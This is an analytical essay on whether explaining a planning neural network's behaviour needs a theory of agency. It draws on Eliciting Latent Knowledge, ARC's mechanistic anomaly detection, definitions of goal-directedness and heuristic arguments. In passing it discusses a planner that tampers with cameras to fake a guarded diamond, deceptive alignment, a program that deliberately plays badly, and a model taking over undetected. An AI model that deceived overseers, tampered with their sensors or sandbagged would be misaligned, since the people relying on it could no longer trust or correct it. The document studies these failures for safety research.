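# Whether explaining a planning model's behavior requires a theory of its agency

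## The question and the argument behind it

For much of what trained neural networks do, an account of their arithmetic seems like the right sort of explanation. But some networks search over options, plan ahead or mislead the people testing them, and the natural explanation of that behavior mentions the network's goals. AI safety researchers disagree about whether an adequate explanation has to mention goals and, if so, whether they need a general theory of what it means for a machine to have them. Their usual example is a diamond in a vault.

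### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and actuators, in which an AI system guards a diamond against thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so the AI works them for her. The system's core is a learned predictor. Given what the camera has shown so far and a sequence of actions, it predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate the predicted videos, engineers train another model to imitate the ratings, and the system searches for action sequences whose predicted videos rate well.

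Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One that traps the robber can look the same on the predicted video as one that swaps the diamond for a fake or interferes with the camera. Extra cameras help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them. They argue that a capable enough planner might defeat every camera, and that an owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect herself from her own security system is already in a bad position.

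Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents about the world, even when humans cannot check the answer. A predictor that correctly predicts what a video will show after tampering must in some way represent the tampering, so people would rather ask the predictor what happened. This is hard to train because human labels fit two kinds of reporter equally well. One translates the predictor's internal picture into human terms, and the other works out what a human would conclude from the video. The two agree wherever humans judge correctly, so ordinary training gives no reason to expect one over the other, but they give different answers when the tampering is good enough to fool people.

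From the start, Christiano and colleagues wanted to avoid appealing to an AI's goals, and they chose their questions accordingly. "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" concerns an objective fact about a room. They contrast such questions with claims about what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying", which they would rather not have to settle.

### Weights, planning and search

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers *x*, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a simple fixed function σ to each sum, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The layer's output is σ(*Wx* + *b*), where the numbers in *W* and *b* are the weights. A large model can have trillions of them. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, which nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error on a batch of examples and repeats this many times.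 Once training stops, anyone who has the weights can calculate what the model will do with any input, but people still lack an explanation of why this arithmetic amounts to good chess, or to a correct prediction about a diamond.

Planning means choosing present actions using internal representations of later actions or their consequences. Internal search is more specific, because the model must generate several candidate actions or plans, score them and select by score. A chess network that represents the square its knight should reach, and moves accordingly, has planned even if it never compared that square with any other. In the SmartVault as Christiano and colleagues describe it, engineers wrote the search procedure, so anyone can learn what the system optimizes by reading the code and finding the model of human ratings. Identifying the objective is harder when gradient descent builds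 the search into the weights because searching happened to lower the error. The resulting model is a learned optimizer, meaning that it runs an internal search for options that score high on an internally represented objective. That objective isn't written in the code, and it may not match the one the engineers had in mind.

### ARC and agent foundations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that looks for formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behavior. Its work resembles other research on the insides of networks, but *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* explains that ARC wants a mathematical notion of "explanation", so that computers can find and use explanations without a human having to understand them. Proof is too strict a standard for this, so ARC works with heuristic arguments, which are quantitative but can turn out wrong. Paul Christiano, who came back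 as executive director in 2026, describes the current plan in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The plan is to explain how a network behaves in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and use the prediction to train it better. He rests the plan on two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon was. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had lost faith in the plan, puts that chance near zero in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025).

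Neither of the two bets mentions goals or agents.

Agent foundations is the research field that seeks a theory of agency, a general formal account of what it is for a physical or computational system to have goals and pursue them. Much of the field developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Nate Soares of MIRI has argued with Christiano over related questions. Economics and computer science already model a goal-directed agent as something that assigns a number to every possible outcome and takes the action with the highest expected number. But that model places the agent outside the world, gives it enough computing power to consider every possibility, and takes the boundary between the agent and the world as given. A robot or an AI system is part of the world it acts on, is too small to hold a complete picture of that world, and can alter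 the machinery that makes its choices. Researchers in the field want a theory that covers such agents and, ideally, lets them tell from a physical description alone whether a system has goals and what those goals are. They don't have such a theory yet, and few of them expect one soon.

### Two explanations of one prediction

In late 2022, Christiano drew the distinction central to the dispute in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. On ordinary days, the diamond appears on camera because it is there, and the predictor's outputs follow a very specific pattern: millions of pixels form a diamond, the views from several cameras agree, and the diamond stays the same from one frame to the next. Why does the predictor produce this pattern?

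One answer is that its makers trained it to match reality, and in reality diamonds stay where they are. Christiano suggests calling this the teleological explanation, which cites the process that shaped the model and what that process was for. The mechanistic explanation leaves out where the model came from. It treats the model as a set of weights and explains why this computation, run on these inputs, produces this pattern. Two models can have the same teleological explanation here but different mechanistic ones. A crude predictor might contain a list of objects and a built-in rule that objects persist. A more elaborate one might simulate physics, so that the diamond persists because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

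That sameness is a defect for the owner of the vault. The model learned in training to match the cameras, and it matches them just as well when they show a replica. The mechanistic explanation can separate the two cases. Suppose it attributes the picture to light from an undisturbed arrangement of atoms, and a robber swaps the stone for a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same, but the explanation no longer applies because the robber disturbed the arrangement. Christiano proposed a test based on this, called mechanistic anomaly detection, which finds the explanation that covers the trusted cases and then checks whether it also covers the new one. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by a staff member who speaks for himself, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly on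 hold.

Christiano also gives a reason why the mechanistic explanation should exist at all. The weights, he writes, "screen off the training process". The phrase comes from probability theory. Write *B* for the model's behavior, *W* for its weights, *X* for its inputs and *T* for the history of its training. Then

P(*B* | *W*, *X*, *T*) = P(*B* | *W*, *X*).

Someone who knows a model's weights and inputs learns nothing more about its behavior from its training history. If engineers trained one model to guard diamonds, and a random number generator happened to produce a second model with the same weights, the two would behave identically given the same inputs. Any explanation of the first model's behavior must therefore also apply to the second, which has no training history.

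This argument correctly shows that an explanation need not mention the training process. It does not show the same for a goal that the model itself represents, because such a goal, if there is one, is a feature of the weights. Matolcsi calls explanations that cite goals of this kind "teleological". He gives the example of explaining why there will be food in the shop tomorrow by saying that the shop has competent employees whose job is to fill the shelves, even though he does not know where they buy the food. He expects a formal explanation of why a diamond shows up on camera to contain steps of the same form. This view is compatible with everything Christiano wrote in 2022 about screening off.

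The explanation can be hard to find even if the weights screen off the training history. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from the code beyond its inputs and outputs. If an algorithm can be hidden that well in a model's weights, inspecting the finished model won't reveal it in the worst case. ARC proposes to watch the training instead and record structure as gradient descent adds it. This makes the training history a place to look for the explanation, and perhaps more than that, since ARC is considering whether the record should take the form of short programs that would generate the same network again.

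### The argument

Several people have worried that an explanation meant to avoid goals will end up relying on them somewhere. The argument below is this report's reconstruction of that worry, and its wording should not be attributed to any critic of ARC.

1. The behaviors that matter most for safety come from search, planning or deception.
2. An adequate explanation of these behaviors must use concepts of goals and optimization.
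3. Using these concepts in a formal explanation requires a formal theory of them.

Therefore, programs that look for formal explanations of neural networks must solve the central problems of agent foundations.

If the argument works, Christiano's two bets depend on a third, that the theory of agency will make progress on its main problem, where it has been stuck for years. One attraction of ARC's approach is that it seems to avoid that problem by treating a model's goal as one more pattern in its computation, to be explained like the others.

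ARC grants something close to premise 1. Its 2026 reply to Matolcsi describes interesting internal work, such as algorithms for planning, memory and inference, as a precondition for misalignment. The case that worries people most is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal that it will pursue later. It is hard to see how a model could do that without some planning. The premise still needs the word "most", because the reporter that works out what a human would conclude from the video will misinform the vault's owner about a theft, and nothing in it has to aim at doing so.

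Premise 2 divides people more sharply. Matolcsi thinks that in a world full of agents, there is no concise way to explain events without referring to what agents want. But he adds that an explanation entirely of this kind would be fatal, because "the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" fits honest protection and tampering equally well. In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, a reader asked how ARC's methods would deal with a chess program that sometimes chooses not to play well. A reply from ARC's side said that the methods would never output that the program "is not trying". One would instead ask how likely the program is to win, and get a lower number in the games where it is not trying, because the explanation has to capture whatever mechanism links trying to winning, even if it never names the goal.

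This answer is slightly awkward because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) states its purpose in terms that its outputs will not contain. ARC defines intent alignment as designing AI systems that are trying to do what their operators want, so someone has to infer from the numbers what a system is trying to do.

Biologists have argued over a similar question for much longer. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, holds that natural selection is a mechanistic process and that teleological explanations in biology are nonetheless "indispensable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* reports Ernst Mayr's list of reasons for distrusting such explanations, including that they seem to let future outcomes cause present traits and to attribute minds to things that have none. According to an older version of the entry, philosophers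 who want to keep teleology within natural science are split between those who would reduce it to forms of description found elsewhere in science and those who think it cannot be eliminated. Premise 2 needs the second, stronger view. The biological precedent does show that the existence of an underlying mechanism, which nobody in this dispute denies, does not settle the matter. But it supports the premise less than it first appears to, because much of the biological debate is about how organisms came to have the structures they have. Once a neural network's weights are given, how it came to have them makes no further difference to its behavior.

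The case for premise 3 depends on the word "formal". A human reader can use common sense to fill in a loose idea of a goal, but a computer that has to find, check and apply an explanation has no common sense to draw on, so each concept in the explanation needs a definition. But defining a concept for one case requires much less than a general theory. For decades programmers have written chess engines that score positions and search for the best ones, and they specified the objective exactly without having to know what agency is in general. Objectives that gradient descent has found may be harder to write down.

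### What "requires" can mean

Premises 2 and 3 both depend on a claim of necessity, but people who accept or reject them often mean different things by "necessary". Researchers might need the concept of a goal to state an explanation, to find it, or only to use it in making a safety decision.

Goal concepts are necessary for stating an explanation if every adequate account of why these weights produce this behavior contains them. A complete trace of the arithmetic is correct and contains no goals. A defender of premise 2 will reply that the trace is inadequate because it covers one run and doesn't show what would happen on the next. ARC agrees, and wants a far more compressed account. The two sides disagree about whether that account must have a part that means "goal", or only parts that do what a goal does.

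Finding an explanation is different from stating it. A researcher who suspects that a network scores candidate moves will look for the scores, and without that suspicion she might not recognize them. Once she has found them, she can write out the equations without mentioning the suspicion. Training history plays the same role in ARC's current plan, where the search for the explanation needs it but the explanation may not need to mention it. For finding an explanation, premise 2 could easily be true while premise 3 is false, because a rough idea of a goal is enough to tell a person where to look. It may not be enough for an algorithm, but gradient descent produced the planning network without a theory of agency, and Christiano hopes that it could find the explanation too.

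To decide whether a plan is safe to approve, the owner of the vault must know which mechanisms count as protecting the diamond and which as tampering. One reader of *Returning to ARC* objected that the weights determine what computation occurs but cannot determine which distinctions within it matter to people. ARC's side partly conceded the point. It said that ARC's methods might estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if someone investigated an incident, and that this number should jump when a model starts trying to take over. The number would not jump if the model took over in a way that no investigation would notice. For that case, ARC's side said, philosophical work remains on how to refer to the causes of what people observe and not merely to the observations. That work seems to call for some theory, but a theory of how to refer to a diamond is not obviously a theory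 of agency, and someone could have one without the other.

The argument is valid only if "requires" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Suppose people need goal concepts to find explanations but not to state them, and a formal theory is necessary only when the stated explanation uses those concepts. Then each premise is true in one sense of "requires" and false in the other, so the conclusion does not follow. To establish the conclusion, a critic of ARC has to pick one sense and show that both premises are true in that sense.

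## What it means to say that a model has a goal

Whether an explanation of a planning network has to mention goals depends on what "goal" means, and researchers use the word in at least four ways. Some say that a system has a goal if an observer can predict it well by assuming it has one. Others require the system to contain a search and an objective that the search uses. A third group measures how closely the system's behavior fits an objective, and a fourth asks how the system would behave if its actions had different effects.

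People have goals under all four definitions and rocks have them under none, so less obvious cases are needed to show how the definitions differ. A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is colder than a set temperature and off when it is warmer. A traditional chess engine looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach and plays toward the best one. A giant lookup table lists the engine's move for every possible position. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to build this table, but its moves would match the engine's exactly. The last machine is a neural network that has learned thousands of rules of thumb about chess. Each rule counts for or against certain moves, and the network plays the move with the most support, without looking ahead.

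### Goals as a way of predicting

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out its physical makeup and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its makers intended, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. One starts by assuming that it is perfectly rational, and assumes less rationality where the facts don't fit.

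The strategy works on a chess computer. An opponent can predict that the computer won't take her knight because it "knows" that it would then lose a rook. Dennett also applies the strategy to thermostats, though more modestly, and even to clams. He claims that anything whose behavior we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really does have beliefs and desires, and that having them is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

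By this standard the lookup table has the same goal as the engine, since a player who predicts the engine's moves by assuming it wants to win will predict the table's moves equally well. The network of heuristics also has the goal, at least in positions where its rules of thumb work. None of these machines needs a part that corresponds to the goal. Premise 2, which holds that an adequate explanation must use goal concepts, is therefore hard to support on this definition alone. People take the intentional stance because they don't know the mechanism, and someone who has explained the mechanism may no longer need the stance, although Dennett argues that without it she would miss a real pattern.

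### Goals as part of the machinery

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) bases its notion of a learned optimizer on a stricter definition. Any system, trained or not, is an optimizer if it searches internally for options that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, as people designed it to, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search.

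"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the objective a system uses from its behavioral objective, which is the one an observer would infer from its behavior. Everything has a behavioral objective. A bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but nobody learns anything from that. The distinction matters when more than one objective fits a system's behavior in training. Suppose engineers train a program to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and both fit what it did in training. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, where it goes depends on the objective it uses.

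The chess engine is an optimizer by this definition, though not a learned one, since programmers wrote its search. The thermostat and the lookup table aren't, because neither compares options. The network of heuristics is harder to classify. It scores every move and plays the highest-scoring one, which resembles a search. But an image classifier picks a label in the same way, and Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are not, in general, optimizers. The network seems to differ from an optimizer because its scores combine heuristics and do not measure how well each move serves an objective. The definition leaves this distinction vague, and a real network could easily be a borderline case. Hubinger and colleagues also admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

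This definition has a large advantage for mechanistic explanation, because citing a model's objective means pointing to part of its computation. If premise 2 uses "goal" in this sense, it may well be true of a model that searches, but premise 3, which demands a formal theory, looks weaker. Someone who has found the scores and the comparison in the weights is in the same position as the programmers of a chess engine, who needed no such theory.

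### Goals as a good fit

Two groups have turned the intentional stance into a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability of a system's actions first if it is a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, and then if it is an agent, which does what best serves some goal apart from occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is the second probability divided by the sum of the two. Each is an average over many possible devices or goals, so it is low if only one option in a huge range predicts the actions well.

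They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four colored balloons. A device could react only to its last move and the square in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ rules. An agent could have one of four goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as probable as the device description. The agent description was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When the triangle ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall, the device description was much more probable, even though an observer might have said the triangle wanted to avoid walls.

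Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on the "knife edge" because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. They are more confident in attributing a goal to the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. The network plays well even without the tree search normally paired with it, and saying that it wants to win is far shorter than listing its weights. The lookup table gets the same result as the chess engine because the calculation uses only behavior.

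Devices and agents overlap if a device can be any program, because some programs store a goal and work out the best action for achieving it. Describing an agent as a device then lengthens the description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a general planning program. A mechanical description can therefore be nearly the same as a goal description, provided that the mechanical one is compact.

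MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do without a definition of a device. They compare predictions based on a goal with random guessing. Let π be the system's policy, which gives the probability of each action *a* in each situation *s*. Let *n* be the number of available actions and *U* a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For a single decision, the system's maximum entropy goal-directedness toward *U* is

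max over β of E[ log π_β(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ],

where the average E runs over what the real system does, and

π_β(*a* | *s*) = exp(β · E[*U* | *a*, *s*]) / Σ exp(β · E[*U* | *a*′, *s*]),

with the sum running over all available actions *a*′. The policy π_β belongs to an imaginary pursuer of *U*, and β sets how competent it is. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. The score uses whichever β predicts the real system best and measures how far the prediction beats a random guess. For a series of decisions, one adds up the terms.

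Suppose a mouse can smell whether cheese is to its left or right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. Let *U* be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if not. The best β is log 2, which makes the imaginary mouse also go toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The resulting predictions have an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A thermostat's decision to turn the heat on or off has the same maximum, while a choice among 30 legal chess moves could score up to log 30, or about 3.4. A single chess move can therefore provide more evidence of a goal than a single thermostat decision.

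The score also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. If a system is pursuing an outcome the researcher didn't consider, its score can be misleadingly low.

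### Goals as readiness to adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper uses this example against the method of Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system actually does.

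Kenton and colleagues explain the test with another mouse, this one standing on ice between two squares. It ends up in the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips into the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Experimenters then change that probability to 0.1 and run many trials so that the mouse can learn about the change. If it switches to going left, its decision rule depends on where the cheese tends to be. Kenton and colleagues draw this dependence as an arrow in a causal graph, from the variable that governs the cheese's location to the variable that governs the mouse's decisions. They give a procedure for finding such arrows by experiment and, under suitable assumptions, for using them to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve.

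The thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They generally don't count the trained policy as one, because its weights no longer change.

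This is in tension with Christiano's point that the weights screen off the training process. If the goal belongs to the model and its training together, and the weights and inputs already determine what the model does, then an explanation of the finished model's behavior can leave out the goal. An important exception is that a language model might read in its instructions that two commands have swapped effects, and swap its own commands accordingly. It would then adapt without any change to its weights, and whatever made it adapt could be found in the weights.

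### Where the verdicts differ

The thermostat verdicts below come mainly from the papers. Most of the chess entries apply the definitions to cases built to separate them.

| Account | Thermostat | Chess engine | Lookup table of the engine's moves | Heuristics without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Yes, modestly | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as it plays well |
| Internal search for a represented objective | No | Yes | No | No, though the line is vague |
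| Agent or device | Borderline | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | Can reach its maximum, which is low per decision | High for winning | Same as the engine | Lower than the engine if it plays worse |
| Adapts when its actions have new effects | No, but yes with its designers | Yes, if it receives the new rules | No, but yes with whoever compiled it | No, but yes with its training |

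The engine's "yes" in the last row depends on whether we count entering a new rule as informing the engine or as building a new one. If knights start to move differently and someone enters the new rule, the engine will search with it and find new moves. Calling this informing seems fair, because the rest of the engine stays the same and the new moves follow without further work. The lookup table, by contrast, would need a new entry for almost every position.

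The engine and its table make the same moves, so an account based only on behavior has to treat them alike. Internally they are very different, because the engine computes and compares scores, which an explanation of its play would have to describe in some form, while the table contains only a list of moves. The entry for a position is enough to explain the move the table plays there, but not why the entries make up such good chess. If premise 2 is about behavior in general, the table is a counterexample, at least for single moves. If the premise is about models that search, the table is irrelevant, and critics of the Alignment Research Center have to show that the models they worry about resemble the engine.

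### One behavior, two opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior does not fix a system's goal, even for an observer who knows everything the system would do in every situation. This is a worse problem for an observer who relies on behavior than the lookup table. It also differs from the problem of the red doors, where a test with a blue door would help, because this observer already knows the result of every test. Armstrong and Mindermann write about inferring human preferences, but their proof uses no facts about humans.

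They split a system into a reward and a planner. The reward *R* gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner *p* turns a reward into a policy, and it contains all of the system's skill and all of its mistakes. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. Now define a second planner, −*p*, which treats each reward as *p* treats its negative:

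(−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*).

Give this planner the negative reward, and the two minus signs cancel:

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*) = π.

In chess, the reward function *R* could reward winning, and the planner *p* could choose moves that lead to high reward. Then −*R* rewards losing, and −*p* chooses moves that lead to low reward. An engine with the goal of winning that plays well makes the same moves as an engine with the goal of losing that always chooses the worst moves for that goal. Any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy.

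Armstrong and Mindermann find that favoring simpler explanations does not rule out the perverse story. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Getting from (*p*, *R*) to (−*p*, −*R*) takes a couple of minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple in any reasonable programming language. Some of the simplest pairs are absurd. One combines a planner that has the whole policy built in with a reward that is always zero, and another rewards the system for doing whatever it does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without claiming a proof, that the pair a sensible person would choose is more complex than these, because describing it requires specifying exactly how the system falls short of rationality, and people disagree about what rationality requires. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about goals or planning that observation alone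 cannot supply, and that people must share such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

The measure MacDermott and colleagues propose has the same symmetry. The competence β can be negative, so a policy that always avoids the cheese scores as highly for the goal of getting it as a policy that always finds it. They mention that one could put a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than chance, a sensible convention that would remove the symmetry.

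### What the weights settle

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the policy but cannot look inside the system. Suppose a researcher can, and finds that a network computes a number *V*(*a*) for each candidate move *a* and plays the move with the highest number. This doesn't settle whether the network wants to win, because she could equally describe the same computation as assigning each move a penalty, −*V*(*a*), and playing the move with the lowest penalty.

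The same ambiguity exists in the weights. Suppose that one layer computes *V* = *w* · *h*, where *h* is a list of internal numbers and *w* a list of weights, and a later layer multiplies *V* by a weight *u*. Replacing *w* with −*w* and *u* with −*u* changes the sign of *V* but leaves *uV*, and therefore every output of the network, unchanged. An engineer might call *V* a value in the first network and a cost in the second. So the weights don't determine whether (*p*, *R*) or (−*p*, −*R*) is the right description, but no behavior or further fact about the mechanism depends on which label people use.

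The network's choices rank outcomes the same way whichever label the researcher has chosen. If one move leads to checkmating the opponent and another to being checkmated, the network plays the first. "The network has the goal of winning" can then mean that its search selects wins over draws and draws over losses, and the weights determine whether this is true.

The weights also rule out some of the absurd pairs. A researcher can raise the network's stored number for one move and see whether the network then plays it. If the policy were simply built in and the reward were zero, the change would make no difference, so a switch to that move would rule out this pair, even though it fits the original moves.

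It can also be unclear whether a model is pursuing something as a goal or as a means. Suppose that the engine's score takes off points for doubled pawns, which are usually a weakness. The engine could be described as wanting to avoid doubled pawns, or as wanting to win and treating them as a sign of trouble. The weights determine what it will play in every position, including those where doubled pawns do no harm, but they don't separate the goal from the means. Many safety decisions don't require that distinction. If the planner in the SmartVault ranks a plan that puts a fake diamond in front of the camera as highly as one that stops the thief, the owner should reject the planner, whether it "wants" pictures or wants diamonds and trusts the camera too much. She may also want to know whether better information would change its choices. That depends on how the computation responds to other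 inputs, which the weights also determine.

### The case against measuring goals

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure a system's goal-directedness objectively, either from its behavior or from its internals. In their view, a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard begin with cases in which MacDermott and colleagues' measure seems to go wrong. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random serves the goal of getting cheese as well as any other behavior does. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero if the system cannot affect the outcome, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviors are equally directed toward the cheese. They next replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse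 whichever way it goes, and suggest that the result depends on how one sets up the problem. But the formula gives a score of zero whenever every action has the same expected utility, because π_β then assigns all actions the same probability for every β. A score of zero for every behavior means that none of them is evidence of the goal, which seems right.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is more serious. One can always make the description of a goal more specific, and they see no general way to decide which description is correct. They ask, for example, whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, and whether it wants to eat now or claim the cheese and eat later. But experiments could answer several of their questions. Someone could swap the cheese and see whether the mouse chases the replacement. Even with all the answers, people may still disagree about which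 short phrase to call "the goal", while agreeing on everything the mouse would do. Similarly, a car's speed depends on the choice of reference frame, but its speed relative to the road is still objective.

Dennett's position supports this reply. Rajcic and Søgaard hold that anyone who ascribes goals for their predictive value gives up objective measurement, since several ascriptions may predict equally well. Dennett calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon" discernible only by adopting a predictive strategy. How well that strategy predicts a system's behavior is a fact about the system. When two ascriptions predict equally well, whatever they have in common can still be objective. For example, (*p*, *R*) and (−*p*, −*R*) share the ranking of outcomes.

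A further objection is that the measure is hard to compute when there is more than one agent. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the amount of computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MacDermott and colleagues expect their measure to become intractable in large settings. This is a serious practical limit, but a quantity can still have a definite value when it is impractical to compute.

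Rajcic and Søgaard offer experimental evidence against mechanistic measures. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither the linear nor the nonlinear classifiers did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly and that too many different sets of weights can implement the same goal.

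The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion. The networks sorted points into two groups without planning or searching, so they had no internal objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. A classifier's failure to extract something from raw weights also doesn't show that the weights lack it. Reordering a network's hidden units can produce a very different list of weights that computes the same function. Someone who ran each network on examples from both tasks could usually tell which task it had learned, using only its weights and some inputs. The result is a reason not to look for goals by pattern-matching on weights without first working out what the weights compute.

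Rajcic and Søgaard make a better case with research on animals. They cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues on mice whose brains tracked their progress through the steps of a task without needing an explicit representation of the goal. A neural network could work like this too. An explanation of its behavior would then describe how it tracks its progress, and a researcher looking for a stored objective would not find one. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to study such behavior in simulations with many agents, but they accept the existing measures in suitable settings, as long as people state the assumptions behind them.

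Of their objections, the hardest for a mechanistic account to answer is that the environment partly determines what a goal is. A mouse may have learned to search for cheese while representing only something yellow. The weights of a comparable network would fix how it ranks yellow things, but whether those things are cheese depends on its surroundings. The same problem arises in the SmartVault, where a planner might rank plans by an internal feature that accompanied a real diamond throughout training. An explanation that covers the properties of the inputs can describe how light and cameras produced this feature, and so when the feature and the diamond will stop occurring together. But it won't establish whether the feature stood for the diamond or for the light the diamond reflected. Settling that requires an account of what internal states refer to, which is the part of the problem that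 ARC's side had already left to philosophy.

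## How a heuristic argument could explain a search without naming a goal

Premise 2 holds that an adequate explanation of a search must use concepts of goals and optimization. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for explanations made of probabilities and correlations among a network's internal numbers. If such an explanation can account for what a search selects, that would count against premise 2, at least as a claim about what an explanation has to state. ARC has developed the main ideas using logic circuits, a cellular automaton and random networks, and they are simple enough to apply by hand to a toy planner.

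### Independence by default

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains why ARC doesn't rely on proof. A proof about a network has to cover every way its parts might interact, including ways irrelevant to the behavior being explained. Each interaction adds an error term, and the proof has to use the worst case for all of them. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others saw this effect in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, when they proved lower bounds on its accuracy at a simple task. Checking every input gave the tightest bound but the longest proof, and shorter proofs gave looser bounds.

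A heuristic argument begins with the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For two numbers *X* and *Y* that vary with the input, the default is that the average of their product equals the product of their averages. Once someone notices that they rise and fall together, the argument adds a correction:

E[*XY*] = E[*X*] · E[*Y*] + Cov(*X*, *Y*).

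Nobody has proved that a tenth of pi's decimal digits are zeros, but that is the best guess until someone finds a pattern in the digits. People who study the insides of neural networks already reason this way. When they explain how one curve-detecting neuron feeds another, they assume that no third neuron cancels the signal, because nobody has found one.

Gabriel Wu, while visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic argument for the same small transformer. He estimated the error terms that the proofs had bounded, and his accuracy estimates came much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proofs' bounds did. The model's task was to find the largest of several numbers, which is also the last step of a search.

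### Counting surprise

If anyone can revise an argument, researchers need a way to tell whether a revision is an improvement. ARC proposes counting surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss. The total adds the surprise of the assumptions and chance observations that the explanation relies on to the surprise that the behavior still holds for someone who has the explanation.

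ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
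| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

Without an explanation, the outputs look like 256 coin tosses that all came up TRUE. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three times in four, so noticing that the last gate is an OR reduces the surprise per output from 1 bit to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415. Including the pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits to the explanation and reduces the total surprise by barely more than that. The pattern becomes more useful once someone also notices how the AND and OR gates match, because the two patterns together mean that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other. For any input, one half is therefore TRUE, so the OR of the two is always TRUE.

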